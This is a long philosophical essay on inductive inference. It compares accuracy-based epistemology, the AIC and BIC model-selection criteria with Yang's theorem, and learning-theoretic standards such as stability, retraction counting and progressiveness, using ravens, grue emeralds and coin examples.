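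Geometry explains why the argument works for every incoherent pair. The two credences define a point in a square, where the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the two possible worlds. The coherent pairs lie on the line between these corners, and the Brier score is the squared distance to the corner that represents the actual world. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it reduces the squared distance to both corners by the same amount. For example, moving from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.75, 0.25) lowers the score by 0.045 in both worlds. Moving along the line brings a person closer to one corner and further from the other, so no alternative scores better than a coherent pair in both worlds. Bruno de Finetti had proved the general theorem for the Brier score, and Joyce extended it to a family of other measures.

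The argument depends on the choice of measure. If the penalty is the plain distance |c(X) − w(X)|, the credences (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a total penalty of 1, and the case against incoherence disappears. Patrick Maher raised this objection in 2002. A common reply is that plain distance rewards exaggeration. A person with credence 0.7 in a proposition expects a penalty of 0.42 if she keeps that credence and only 0.30 if she moves to certainty, though she has learned nothing. With squared distance she expects 0.21 if she stays and 0.30 if she moves, and she expects no other credence to do better than her own. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The reply has some force, but it assumes that people with coherent credences should be able to keep them, which a critic of coherence need not grant.

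Strictly proper scores also support conditionalization, as Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006. Suppose someone has 50% credence that a coin is a trick coin, which lands heads 80% of the time, and 50% that it is fair. Before seeing one toss, she plans how to respond. If she plans to conditionalize, her credence that it is the trick coin will be 62% after heads and 29% after tails, and she expects a score of 0.225 for this credence. If she plans to ignore the toss, she expects 0.25. She also expects 0.25 if she plans to overreact by moving to 80% after heads and 20% after tails.

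Conditionalization gives the best expected score. That score is a sum with one term for each possible outcome, and each term is proportional to p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², where p is her present credence in Trick given that outcome and q is the credence she plans to adopt if it occurs. Each term is smallest when q = p, which is the plan conditionalization recommends.

Richard Pettigrew's *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016) treats accuracy as the only fundamental value that credences have, and derives further rules from it. One is that a person without evidence should spread her credence evenly. With two possibilities, a credence of 0.5 in one of them scores 0.25 whichever is true, and any other credence scores worse than that in one of the two cases. This argument is based on the worst-case score, whereas the argument for conditionalization is based on an average score weighted by the person's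 own credences.

### Where accuracy and convergence part

Suppose again that a coin is either fair or the trick coin. Someone starts with 99% credence in Trick, ignores the first million tosses, and then conditionalizes on all of them at once. Her credences converge to the truth in both worlds. They even converge uniformly, since a million tosses are enough whichever coin it is. But if the coin is fair, her credence in Trick has a Brier score of 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible, until she conditionalizes. At forty tosses a day, that would take 68 years. Someone who started with the same credence but conditionalized after every toss would have lowered it to about two in a hundred million after 50 heads in 100 tosses.

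The opposite case is a prior that excludes the truth. Suppose a person is certain that a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, when in fact it lands heads 60% of the time. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses she is practically certain that it is fair, although a fair coin gives 600 or more heads in fewer than one in a billion runs of 1,000 tosses. She has conditionalized throughout, so she has minimised her expected inaccuracy at every stage. Her credences are coherent, so no other credences are certain to be more accurate. They are in fact very inaccurate, but she cannot discover this by any calculation that starts from them.

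The convergence standard does not always catch her mistake. If she sincerely rules out every other bias, the set W of possible worlds leaves them out too, and her credences converge to the truth in the worlds that remain. The two standards disagree only if her background assumptions allow a bias of 60% and her prior gives it no weight. This can easily happen to people who choose a prior for convenience, as the traveller did.

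An accuracy-first epistemologist could apply the worst-case reasoning that supports even credences to all the worlds in W. Under the logarithmic score, whose penalty is −ln of the credence in the true hypothesis, a prior that rules out a hypothesis gets an infinite penalty in any world where that hypothesis is true. But a rule based only on the worst case also discourages learning, because evidence can always mislead. With a prior of 50%, conditionalizing on one toss leads to a score above 0.25 if the trick coin lands tails.

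When a prior gives weight to everything the inquirer takes seriously, pursuing accuracy usually leads to convergence. Someone who conditionalizes never expects her Brier score to get worse as data come in. If the data eventually determine the truth, by Doob's theorem she expects her score to go to zero. For her, convergence follows from responding accurately to evidence at each stage and needs no separate argument.

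### Models that predict well

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions that have the same form but differ in the values of adjustable parameters. To make predictions, a scientist first fits the model by choosing the parameter values that make the data most probable. Adding parameters to a model never worsens its fit, but the fit partly reflects noise that will not recur.

Two criteria for choosing a model correct for this by penalising parameters. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, give them as

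AIC = −2 ln L + 2d and BIC = −2 ln L + d ln n,

where L is the probability (or probability density) of the data under the fitted model, d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the sample size. The user picks the model with the lowest value. Hirotugu Akaike derived the first in 1973 as an estimate of how well fitted models will predict new data. Gideon Schwarz derived the second in 1978 from Bayesian reasoning, as an approximation that favours the model with the highest posterior probability when the models start out equally probable.

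In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew philosophers' attention to Akaike's work. Simple models often predict better because they pick up less noise, so the work suggested a reason to prefer simple theories without assuming that the world is simple. It also suited instrumentalism, the view that science should look for useful models and need not look for true ones.

Suppose someone takes n measurements of a quantity μ, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1, and asks whether μ is zero. The model Zero has no adjustable parameter and always predicts 0. The model Free has one parameter and predicts the average of the measurements so far. The squared distances of the n measurements from their own average have an expected sum of n − 1. For n new measurements, the expected sum of squared distances from that same average is n + 1. The difference of 2 equals AIC's penalty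 for one parameter.

The expected squared error in predicting the next measurement is 1 + μ² for Zero and 1 + 1/n for Free. So Zero predicts better on average whenever |μ| < 1/√n, even though it is false unless μ is exactly zero. If μ is 0.05, Zero is the better predictor with fewer than 400 measurements and Free is better with more. An instrumentalist with 100 measurements therefore has a good reason to use Zero, even if she knows it is false.

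AIC picks Free when the average is more than √2/√n from zero, while BIC's threshold is √(ln n)/√n. If μ is zero, AIC wrongly picks Free about 16% of the time at every sample size. Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, notes that AIC here amounts to a test with a confidence level of 84.3%. BIC wrongly picks Free 3.2% of the time at 100 measurements and 0.9% at 1,000, and its error rate goes to zero as n grows. BIC therefore achieves stochastic identification, but AIC does not.

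The same thing happens with less artificial models. In *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, Song (2020) simulated noisy data from a cubic curve and used AIC and BIC to select among polynomials of degree one to five. With 50, 250 and 1,000 data points, AIC selected degree three in 75%, 80% and 78% of runs, and BIC in 92%, 98% and 98.5%.

This hurts BIC's predictions when μ is small but not zero. If μ is 0.05 and there are 1,000 measurements, BIC still picks Zero about 85% of the time and AIC about 43%, although Free predicts better. On average, a user of BIC has about 2.5 times as much avoidable prediction error as someone who always uses Free, and a user of AIC has about 1.6 times as much.

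The table shows the trade-off at larger samples. The worst case is the method's largest avoidable error across all values of μ, as a multiple of the avoidable error from always using Free.

| Measurements | AIC: chance of picking Free if μ = 0 | AIC: worst-case error | BIC: chance of picking Free if μ = 0 | BIC: worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 1.65 | 3.2% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.65 | 0.9% | 4.0 |
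| 1,000,000 | 16% | 1.65 | 0.02% | 7.7 |

An inquirer who cared only about the worst case would not use AIC either, because always using Free does better by that standard. AIC is attractive as a compromise because its avoidable error is 0.57 times that of Free when μ is zero, and it never does much worse than Free for other values of μ.

### Yang's theorem

The last column of the table keeps growing, and a better criterion than BIC would not prevent this. In *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, Yang (2005) proved that if a criterion's chance of selecting the true model approaches one in every world, its worst-case prediction error shrinks more slowly than the best achievable rate, which AIC attains. The theorem covers regression problems, in which one candidate model is a special case of another. Song sets out the proof step by step.

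The proof is short for Zero and Free. When μ is zero, a consistent criterion's chance of picking Free must shrink to zero as n grows. If the criterion uses a cutoff, as AIC and BIC do, the cutoff must therefore have the form k/√n, with k growing without limit. Now suppose that μ is half the cutoff. The average of the measurements is usually within about 1/√n of μ, so for large n it is almost certainly below the cutoff, and the criterion picks Zero. The squared error is then μ², or k²/(4n), which is k²/4 times the error from always using Free. Since k grows without limit, so does this ratio. The ratio also grows without limit for criteria that don't use a cutoff, because by Neyman and Pearson's theory a cutoff test detects positive values of μ at least as often as any other test with the same chance of a false alarm.

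Yang also proved that Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's predictions by its posterior probability instead of choosing one model, cannot attain the best worst-case rate.

Leeb and Pötscher (2007) proved a similar result for estimates of regression coefficients in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*. If a method sets the coefficients that are really zero to exactly zero with probability approaching one, its worst-case squared error, multiplied by n, goes to infinity. They used the same argument that counted against the listing method for the urn, applying it to a coefficient whose true value is a fixed multiple of 1/√n.

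The estimator in their title is Joseph Hodges's, from the 1950s. It outputs zero when the average of n measurements is within n^(−1/4) of zero, and the average otherwise. Lin used the same tolerance for the fair coin. With 10,000 measurements, the estimator's worst-case squared error is about 69 times that of the plain average.

In an earlier paper, *Model Selection and Inference*, Leeb and Pötscher (2005) call it a myth that, in large samples, a consistent choice of model has no effect on the inferences that follow. Suppose a scientist takes 1,000 measurements, applies BIC, and then reports a 95% confidence interval as if the chosen model had been the only candidate. If μ is 0.05, BIC picks Zero 85% of the time, and she reports exactly zero. When BIC picks Free, the sample average is nearly always above 0.083, because otherwise BIC would have picked Zero. Overall, her interval contains the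 true value only about 12% of the time. For any fixed value of μ other than zero, that percentage eventually rises to 95% as the sample grows, but at every sample size there are values of μ for which it is close to zero.

### Whether the bad cases matter

Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, reply that Yang's theorem depends on a peculiar sequence of worlds, in which μ shrinks as n grows, just fast enough to stay below the criterion's cutoff. If μ stayed above the cutoff by a small fixed percentage, the criterion would almost always pick Free and predict well. They add that when μ is a fixed multiple of 1/√n, the error is at most a fixed multiple of the best possible, and they propose leaving out the "extreme, even pathological" values of μ when judging criteria.

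This underestimates the problem for someone with a particular sample. The true value stays fixed as the measurements come in, and the sequence only lists the worst value for each sample size. At 1,000 measurements that value is about 0.08, which is not pathological. Lowering the cutoff would help with this value, but the new cutoff would have its own bad values below it. To exclude them, the inquirer would have to assume that μ is either zero or outside a band whose position depends on the criterion she uses, and she would rarely have grounds for that.

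A better defence of consistency starts by noting that the theorem is about the best worst-case rate, a uniform standard based on the worst world at each sample size. Ding and colleagues contrast this with asymptotic efficiency, a pointwise standard, which requires that in each fixed world the chosen model's avoidable error approach that of the best candidate. Consistency is compatible with asymptotic efficiency. When one of the candidates is true, BIC is efficient and AIC generally is not, and when none is true, AIC is efficient and BIC is not.

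The Bridge criterion, which Ding and colleagues describe, is efficient in both situations and consistent when a candidate is true. It considers only models no larger than the one AIC selects. Its penalty for d parameters is n^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d), so each additional parameter adds less to the penalty than the one before. The large penalties on the first few parameters keep the model small if the truth is simple, and the criterion tends to select the same model as AIC if the truth is very complex.

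Ding and colleagues tested the criteria on simulated time series of 500 values. Each candidate model predicts the next value from a fixed number of preceding values, up to 15. The scores in the table are averages over 100 runs, and a score of 1 means the criterion picked the best predictor available.

| What the next value really depends on | AIC | Bridge | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last 3 values | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
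| The last 10 values | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| All earlier values | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

In the middle row, the true model is among the candidates, so BIC is guaranteed to find it eventually, but with 500 values it picks a model with about four terms and predicts worst. The true model would not predict best either, because estimating all ten coefficients from so little data would introduce too much noise. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) likewise reports simulations in which AIC does much better although the truth has finitely many parameters, and others in which BIC does better although the truth has infinitely many. So knowing whether one of the candidates is true is not enough to choose a criterion for a given sample.

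BIC can also pick the worse predictor at every large sample size, even when the true distribution stays fixed. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models in which the larger model predicts better, but every consistent criterion of BIC's type picks the smaller one with probability approaching one as the sample grows.

However, a consistent method can have a much smaller worst-case error than BIC. The Hannan–Quinn criterion uses a penalty of slightly more than 2 ln ln n per parameter, which Ding and colleagues describe as the smallest that guarantees strong consistency. Strong consistency is Cover's guarantee of only finitely many mistakes with probability one, a higher standard than stochastic identification. For Zero and Free, the criterion's worst-case error at a million measurements is about 3.1 times that of always using Free, compared with 7.7 times for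 BIC. This ratio still grows without limit, as Yang's theorem requires, but so slowly that few users would notice. When μ is zero, the criterion has a 2% chance of wrongly picking Free at that sample size, compared with 0.02% for BIC.

### Lin's reply to the instrumentalist

Lin argues that convergence to the truth matters even to instrumentalists, because "everyone values some truths". Someone who wants the most predictive of several fitted models is asking an empirical question with a true answer. Akaike first asked how well a given fitted model will predict, and then used estimates of this to choose among models. For Lin, Akaike's followers and the statisticians who look for the true model are both seeking true answers, but to different questions. Lin says the same of machine learning, where converging to the most useful classifier means converging to the true answer about which classifier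 is most useful.

This seems right as far as the aim of inquiry goes. Avoidable prediction error is a loss function, just as excess risk was for the watermelons, and the Brier score can serve as one for credences. A method meets the standard of stochastic approximation if, in every world, the chance that its credences' Brier score falls below any given positive threshold approaches one. So an inquirer who cares only about accuracy can still be a convergentist.

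Lin then argues that the choice between AIC and BIC depends on the question and the background assumptions. BIC meets the higher standard for finding the true model. For finding the fitted model that predicts best, theorems of Shibata and Shao imply that AIC converges at the best rate when no candidate is true, and that BIC does when some candidate is true.

In Lin's own definition of an empirical problem, loss depends only on the hypothesis and the world. The question of which fitted model predicts best does not quite match this definition, because the answer also depends on the data. When μ = 0.05, for example, Zero usually predicts better at 100 measurements and Free usually does at 1,000. One fix is to treat the predictions themselves as the hypotheses, with a loss of (h − μ)² for a prediction h. The plain average, AIC and BIC then all meet the standard of stochastic approximation, so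 that standard gives no reason to prefer one of them.

The other way is to let the loss depend on the data as well, and to ask the method to pick whichever fitted model is closer to the truth. If μ is zero, Zero is always closer. Otherwise, the chance that Free is closer approaches one. A method's chance of picking the better predictor therefore approaches one in every world exactly when its chance of picking the true model does. BIC meets this standard and AIC does not. An instrumentalist who accepts achievabilism must then use BIC or another consistent criterion even for prediction, although BIC predicts worse than AIC when μ is 0.05 and there are 1,000 measurements.

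Lin's reply thus resolves the disagreement about whether truth matters but leaves open which errors matter. The instrumentalist who prefers AIC worries about errors at the sample sizes she will actually have, in worlds where effects are small. Lin could add the best worst-case rate to the hierarchy of standards, but by Yang's theorem two achievable standards in it would then conflict. Lin allows for this, saying that the achievabilist thesis would need revising if the correct hierarchy contained standards that cannot be ranked against each other.

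Sometimes the better method depends on how people will use the answer. Ding and colleagues mention medical researchers who must decide which genes deserve costly further experiments. AIC may recommend many genes whose effects are too small to confirm, and BIC guards against this. A forecaster who only wants to predict who will fall ill loses little by including those genes. BIC suits the medical researchers because it tends to leave out small effects, not because it converges to the true model. With 1,000 measurements, it would miss a real effect of 0.05 about 85% of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on whether an effect of that size is worth an experiment.

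## Whether a long-run standard can rule out an inference made today

Forecasters who prefer AIC and gamblers with a fixed number of draws both care about what a method does with the data they will actually have, a concern Rudolf Carnap raised against Reichenbach in 1945. Carnap agreed that a rule is inferior if its estimates do not approach the long-run frequency, but pointed out that infinitely many rules pass this test. They include Reichenbach's "straight rule", which projects the frequency observed so far, and Laplace's rule of succession, which adds an imaginary head and an imaginary tail to the data. After three heads in three tosses, the straight rule estimates the frequency of heads at 1 and Laplace's rule at 4/5. The two estimates converge as data accumulate, so Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to prefer either of them today.

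Carnap called for "a more general and stronger method" of comparing rules. According to *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (Genin, 2018), he never proposed one that did not depend on a choice of prior. Schulte reports that Wesley Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's approach needs to be supplemented with pure norms of rationality, such as Bayesian ones.

### Ten black ravens

Both of Carnap's rules are sensible, but absurd methods can converge too. Suppose an ornithologist's method outputs No, "not all ravens are black", after each of the first ten ravens, even if all ten are black. From the eleventh raven on, it outputs Yes if every raven so far has been black and No otherwise, as the bold method does.

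One method concludes that some raven is not black until it has seen eleven black ravens, and then concludes that all ravens are black unless a white one appears. If every raven in the sequence is black, the method is right from the eleventh raven on. If the sequence contains a white raven, the method is right from the first white raven on, if not before. It therefore converges to the truth on every possible sequence, and it would still do so if it needed a trillion black ravens before changing its answer. Philosophers call its initial inference counterinduction, because it treats a run of black ravens as a reason to conclude that some raven is not black.

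### Holding on to the truth

Lin replies with a strategy that goes back to Putnam. In the raven problem, a method can meet a higher standard than pointwise convergence, so an achievabilist has to ask for more. Lin adds stability, which requires that, in every world, once the method outputs the true hypothesis, it keeps outputting it as more data come in. Lin traces this ideal to Plato's *Meno*, where true opinions are not worth much until something ties them down.

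The ornithologist's method is not stable. Suppose the twentieth raven is the first white one, so the true answer is No. The method outputs No for ten ravens, outputs Yes for the next nine, and then returns to No.

Lin proves that every convergent counterinductive method for the ravens has this defect. Suppose a method M converges in every world and outputs No after n ravens, all black.

1. If all ravens are black, M must settle on Yes. So there is some larger number m such that M outputs Yes after m black ravens.
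2. The next raven could be white. In the world where it is, No is the truth, and M still outputs No after n ravens and Yes after m.
3. In that world M had the truth and dropped it, so M is not stable.

The bold method is stable. If all ravens are black, it outputs Yes throughout. Otherwise it first outputs the truth when a nonblack raven appears, and it never changes its output again. Since a method can be stable and converge in every world, achievabilism requires both, so the ornithologist may not infer "not all ravens are black" from ten black ravens or any other number of them.

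Lin also considers a higher standard, perfect monotonicity, under which a method never outputs a falsehood. No method that converges in the raven problem can meet it, because such a method must at some point output Yes if every raven observed is black, even though the next one could be white.

Stability alone does not rule out counterinduction. A method that always outputs No is perfectly stable, and it fails only because it never finds the truth if all ravens are black. A stable method may output No after some black ravens or Yes after more of them, but not both. Convergence requires the later Yes, so the two requirements together rule out the earlier No. Lin compares this to a party guest who may drink or drive but not both, and who therefore must not drink if she must drive. Any rule that connects a method's early outputs to its later ones, as conditionalization does for Bayesians, can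 turn a long-run requirement into a short-run one in this way.

### Simpler hypotheses first

The raven proof is a special case of what Lin calls the Ockham stability theorem. A hypothesis fits a finite data sequence if, in some possible world, the hypothesis is true and the data begin with that sequence. Hypothesis A is simpler than hypothesis B if B fits every sequence that A fits and at least one more. "All ravens are black" fits only runs of black ravens, while its negation fits every finite sequence, because a nonblack raven may always come later. "All ravens are black" is therefore simpler.

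According to the theorem, a method that converges in every world is stable exactly when it follows two rules. (Lin proves this for a somewhat wider class of methods.)

- Razor: never output a hypothesis if a simpler one also fits the data.
- Tenacity: after outputting a hypothesis, continue to output it for as long as it fits the data.

Tenacity is equivalent to stability. If a method drops a hypothesis that still fits the data, then in some world with those data the hypothesis is true and the method has dropped the truth. The argument for the razor follows the raven proof. Suppose a method outputs h although a simpler hypothesis h′ also fits. If h′ is true, the method must eventually output h′. The data at that point fit h′, so they also fit h, which fits everything h′ fits. In some world with those data, h is true and the method has dropped it.

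Suppose a biologist wants to know how many species of fish live in a lake, and assumes that the number is finite and that every species will eventually turn up in her net. "Exactly two" fits any series of catches with at most two species, and "exactly three" fits any with at most three, so the smaller number is the simpler hypothesis. When she has caught two species, she must not answer three. If she did, and no third species appeared, she would eventually have to change her answer to two, and a third species could still turn up after that, forcing her to change back to three.

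Lin offers such results to philosophers who want theories to be simple but rely on intuition to decide what counts as simple. The theorem implies only that someone who guesses ahead of the data risks later abandoning the truth. It does not assume that the truth is simple.

### Counting changes of mind

Putnam and the learning theorists after him looked at how often a method changes its answer. Schulte counts a retraction whenever a method moves from one hypothesis to another, or from a hypothesis to suspension of judgement. Schulte prefers the methods with the lowest maximum number of retractions among those that converge in every world. In the raven problem, the bold method retracts at most once. The ornithologist's method may retract twice, going from No to Yes and back to No, so this standard excludes it as well.

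The standard has to compare methods by their worst cases, because comparing them world by world can lead researchers to put off changing their minds indefinitely. Schulte's example is a group of researchers who believe that some computer program can match human intelligence. After n failures they could give up the belief, or try one more program first. Trying one more cannot add a retraction and might avoid one. The same reasoning applies after each further failure, so researchers who always followed it would never give up the belief, even if no such program existed.

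Schulte applies the worst-case standard to Goodman's emeralds, which are either all green or grue(t) for some t, meaning that those before the t-th are green and the rest are blue. An inquirer could output grue(10) after five green emeralds and switch to "all green" if the tenth is green. This rule converges to the truth but may retract twice, since a blue emerald could still appear later. The natural rule outputs "all green" until a blue emerald appears, so it retracts at most once. This result does not depend on vocabulary, because someone whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green from then on) would describe the natural rule in other words and find that it still retracts at most once.

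Stability, however, allows the inquirer to guess grue(10), because she would drop the guess only if the tenth emerald were green, and the guess would then be false. Lin's razor does not apply, because neither grue(10) nor "all green" is simpler than the other. Ten green emeralds fit "all green" but not grue(10), while nine green ones followed by a blue one fit grue(10) but not "all green".

Lin prefers stability to a standard that counts all retractions, because such a standard penalizes inquirers for dropping a falsehood, which is good. This objection is correct but incomplete, because the inquirer who guessed grue(10) had no need to adopt that falsehood in the first place.

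The table compares the two standards on four questions. In the last two, the lake may hold any finite number of species.

| Question | Premature answer | Stability | Fewest retractions in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all ravens black? | "No", after ten black ravens | Excludes it | Excludes it |
| Are all emeralds green, or grue(t) for some t? | "Grue(10)", after five green ones | Allows it | Excludes it |
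| How many species live in the lake? | "Three", after catching two | Excludes it | Allows it |
| Do exactly two species live in the lake? | "No", after catching two | No convergent method is stable | Allows it |

In the third row, no method can limit its retractions in advance, so all convergent methods tie in the worst case. In the last row, a convergent method must output No if only one species keeps turning up, Yes if a second then appears and no others do, and No again if a third follows. Genin and Kevin Kelly call such a series of answers forcible, because every convergent method must give it on some possible data. They hold that only forcible changes of mind are justified. Kelly also proved that methods that minimise changes of mind on the way to the truth follow a version of Ockham's razor.

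### When the data come by chance

These results rely on data that can refute a hypothesis. Elliott Sober doubted that they would carry over to hypotheses about chances, which no finite sample refutes. Stability does not carry over, because any finite series of tosses is consistent with both "the coin is fair" and "the coin is unfair". By the tenacity rule, a stable method could therefore never change its answer.

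Genin's substitute is a limit on how far the chance of being right may fall. A convergent method is α-progressive if, in every world and for any two sample sizes n₁ < n₂,

P(true output at n₂) + α > P(true output at n₁).

More data can make the n^(−1/4) rule for the fair coin less likely to give the right answer. Suppose the coin lands heads 95% of the time. With 17 tosses, the rule outputs Unfair only if they all land the same way, which has a 42% chance. With 23 tosses it still requires this, and the chance is only 31%. The rule is therefore not 0.1-progressive, because the chance of the right answer has dropped by more than 10 percentage points. With 24 tosses the rule allows one exception, and the chance rises to 66%.

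Ideally, a method's chance of being right would never fall as the sample grows, but Genin shows that this usually cannot be achieved. For a wide class of problems, there is an α-progressive method for every α above zero, meaning one whose chance of being right never falls by more than α. The method tests hypotheses in order of simplicity, divides α among the tests, and outputs the first hypothesis that is not rejected.

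Genin also proves that an α-progressive method's chance of outputting a hypothesis more complex than the truth is never more than α. The argument is a version of the raven proof. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of outputting Unfair after 50 tosses of a fair coin. Because the method converges, that chance is below 1% at some larger sample size. Both chances are almost the same for a slightly biased coin if its bias is close enough to 0.5. Unfair is the truth for that coin, so the method's chance of outputting the truth falls by about 29 percentage points. If a method's chance of outputting the truth never falls by more than five points, its chance of outputting Unfair for a fair coin must therefore be at most 5% at every sample size, including today's.

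The 0.05-progressive requirement constrains a method after only ten tosses. The method may output Unfair when at least nine tosses land the same way, which happens to a fair coin 2.1% of the time. It cannot lower that threshold to eight, because a fair coin would reach it 10.9% of the time.

This constraint is weaker than the one for ravens, since it limits only the total chance of a premature answer. A fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of strictly alternating over ten tosses, starting with heads. A 0.05-progressive method could therefore output Unfair on that sequence alone, though this would be absurd. Cover's guarantee of finitely many mistakes does not rule this out either, because a method's answers on the first ten tosses do not affect whether its mistakes are finite in number. Leshem compares methods that meet this guarantee to Popper's picture of science, in which evidence keeps refuting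 conjectures until, at some point, it stops.

### A trillion ravens

A method that suspends judgement until it has seen a trillion black ravens, and only then outputs Yes, converges and is stable. Stability thus rules out certain inferences but never requires one to be drawn by a particular time. It even allows a method to keep outputting Yes for a while after a white raven, as long as it has not yet output No.

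Schulte responds by also requiring speed. A convergent method is fast if no other convergent method settles on the truth at least as soon in every world and sooner in some. The bold method settles on Yes at the start if all ravens are black, and on No at the first exception, so the method that waits for a trillion ravens is not fast. Schulte proves that a convergent method is fast exactly when, at every stage, there is some possible continuation of the data on which its current output is true and never changes. A method fails this test if it suspends judgement or outputs a refuted hypothesis. Outputting No after ten black ravens passes, because the next raven could be white. Only the bold method is both fast and stable, since speed alone permits counterinduction and stability alone permits waiting.

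For the ravens, this leaves only one method, which is more than Carnap asked for, but that method concludes that all ravens are black after seeing one, or none. The standards allow either a wait of any length or no wait at all. Neither combination gives the ornithologist a reason to think that a hundred black ravens are enough and two are not. Peirce accepted that the number makes no difference, but few working scientists would.

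She might wait to avoid error, but a limit on the number of errors doesn't help her. Schulte proves that a convergent method can guarantee such a limit only if the evidence is certain to settle the question conclusively at some point, and seeing black ravens never conclusively settles whether all ravens are black. To get a number, she needs either a prior or an assumption, such as that if any ravens are white, at least 1% are.

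Fitzpatrick, quoted by Genin, objects that facts about the path of inquiry give no reason to trust a theory's predictions in practice. Genin gives two replies. The first is that there is nothing more to trusting a prediction than having a justified method for choosing the theory behind it. The second is that prediction is a different question from theory choice and may need a different method. The second reply is more plausible, since the best predictor may not be the true model. But on that reply, the case against counterinduction covers only what the ornithologist believes about all ravens, and she needs another argument to justify a bet on the next one.

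### Whether stability is worth having

The proof against counterinduction depends on worlds in which the first white raven appears after the method has switched to Yes. If the twentieth raven is the first white one, the ornithologist's method is wrong nine times, after the eleventh to the nineteenth ravens. The bold method is wrong nineteen times, including those nine. So stability rules out her method because of what it does in a world where it is the more accurate of the two. Her method is less accurate than the bold method only if all ravens are black, when it makes ten errors and the bold method makes none.

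Someone who cares only about accuracy can therefore reject the argument. Its defenders have to hold that losing a truth is bad in itself, beyond the errors that follow. Genin says that reaching the truth and then disavowing it on receiving more true information is plainly not progress. Schulte mentions Thomas Kuhn's point that a scientific community has to retrain and buy new equipment when it changes theories, but this is a reason to avoid all theory changes, not only those that abandon a truth. Lin leaves the matter partly open, calling the choice of convergence standards and their ranking the two "moving parts" of the theory, on which learning theorists may disagree.

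Carnap's own example suggests that insisting on steadiness can mean accepting too much error. Strict stability is impossible for estimates of a long-run frequency, because any finite data are compatible with any long-run frequency. A natural substitute would require that more data never increase the expected squared error. The straight rule satisfies this from the first toss on. Laplace's rule does not, because for a fair coin its expected squared error rises from 0.028 after one toss to 0.031 after two. Yet the straight rule's errors for that coin are much larger, at 0.25 after one toss and 0.125 after two. After a single toss it estimates the frequency at 0 or 1, while Laplace's rule estimates it at 1/3 or 2/3. Few people would prefer the straight rule just because its error falls steadily.

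### Which question to ask

What stability rules out also depends on how the inquirer divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone has seen five green emeralds. If her question is whether all emeralds are green, stability forbids her to answer No, for the same reason as with the ravens. If her question is which colour pattern the emeralds follow, stability allows her to answer grue(10), which implies that not all emeralds are green.

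Which hypothesis a long-run standard favours also depends on which worlds are considered possible. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, acknowledges that some versions of Goodman's riddle favour a grue hypothesis. To construct such a case, suppose the first nine emeralds are certain to be green, and the rest are either all green, all blue, or blue for a while and then green forever. An inquirer who starts with "all green" may have to retract twice, once when blue emeralds appear and again when green ones return. One who starts with grue(10), the hypothesis that emeralds are blue from the tenth on, retracts at most once, because a green tenth emerald settles the question. Under Schulte's standards, the inquirer should therefore expect blue emeralds even though every emerald so far has been green.

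Schulte replies that a verdict should depend on what the inquirer takes to be possible, but not on her language. This is reasonable, since someone who really believed in those three possibilities would have an unusual view of emeralds. Lin likewise evaluates methods only relative to an empirical problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that learning theory does not aim to describe a universal inductive method.

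Judging methods relative to a problem is less satisfactory when one person has two questions about the same emeralds. A defender could require a method to be stable for the person's question and for every coarser question that its answers settle, wherever this is achievable. The natural rule meets this requirement for the emeralds because, however the hypotheses are grouped, it changes its answer at most once, and only when that answer is false. The guess of grue(10) fails because it implies an unstable answer to whether all emeralds are green. For the lake, the biologist could not require stability on whether there are exactly two species, since no convergent method has it, but she could still require it on how many there are. This proposal goes beyond Lin's theorem, and defending it would require showing that a single method can always meet all the requirements that can be met one at a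 time.

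## What happens when there is not exactly one true hypothesis

If all emeralds are green, then the first ten are green too. An inquirer who counts both statements as answers to one question has two true hypotheses in the same world. Lin's definition of an empirical problem excludes this by requiring exactly one hypothesis with zero loss in each world. Lin imposes this requirement "only for the sake of simplicity" and says a version allowing several true hypotheses would not be hard to write. That is right, but there are several such versions, and which methods succeed depends on the version.

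Requiring exactly one true hypothesis ensures that "the truth" always refers to something. It also means that a method whose loss reaches zero and stays there has settled on one answer, since only one hypothesis has zero loss. Stability depends on the condition too, because if several hypotheses are true, it is unclear whether a method that switches from one to another has dropped the truth.

### Telling worlds apart

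Uniqueness, which requires exactly one true answer in each world, is easy to confuse with identifiability. A question is identifiable if worlds with different true answers always differ in the data they produce, or at least in the probabilities of those data.

The hard raven problem has uniqueness without identifiability, because exactly one of Yes and No is true in every world but white ravens may never be observed. The smoking example does too, because effects of many different sizes are compatible with zero correlation. A question can also be identifiable without uniqueness, as when the two hypotheses about a coin are "the bias is at most 0.6" and "the bias is at least 0.4". Enough tosses reveal the bias as precisely as anyone wants, but both hypotheses are true of a fair coin.

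Overlapping answers can even help when the data cannot separate two worlds. Suppose we add a third answer to the hard raven problem, "no white raven would ever turn up", which is true in both worlds that produce only black ravens. A method that gives this answer until a white raven appears, and No from then on, ends up with a true answer in every world. No method could do this when the only answers were Yes and No. However, the third answer leaves open whether all ravens are black.

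### Nested models and tied classifiers

Several hypotheses can be true at once when one model contains another. If a straight line describes how a crop's yield depends on fertiliser, so does a quadratic curve whose squared term has the coefficient zero. Finding a true model is then too easy a task, because if the largest candidate contains all the others, a method can ignore the data, always output that candidate, and be right whenever any candidate is true. Statisticians therefore look for the smallest true model, which BIC finds with probability approaching one as the sample grows.

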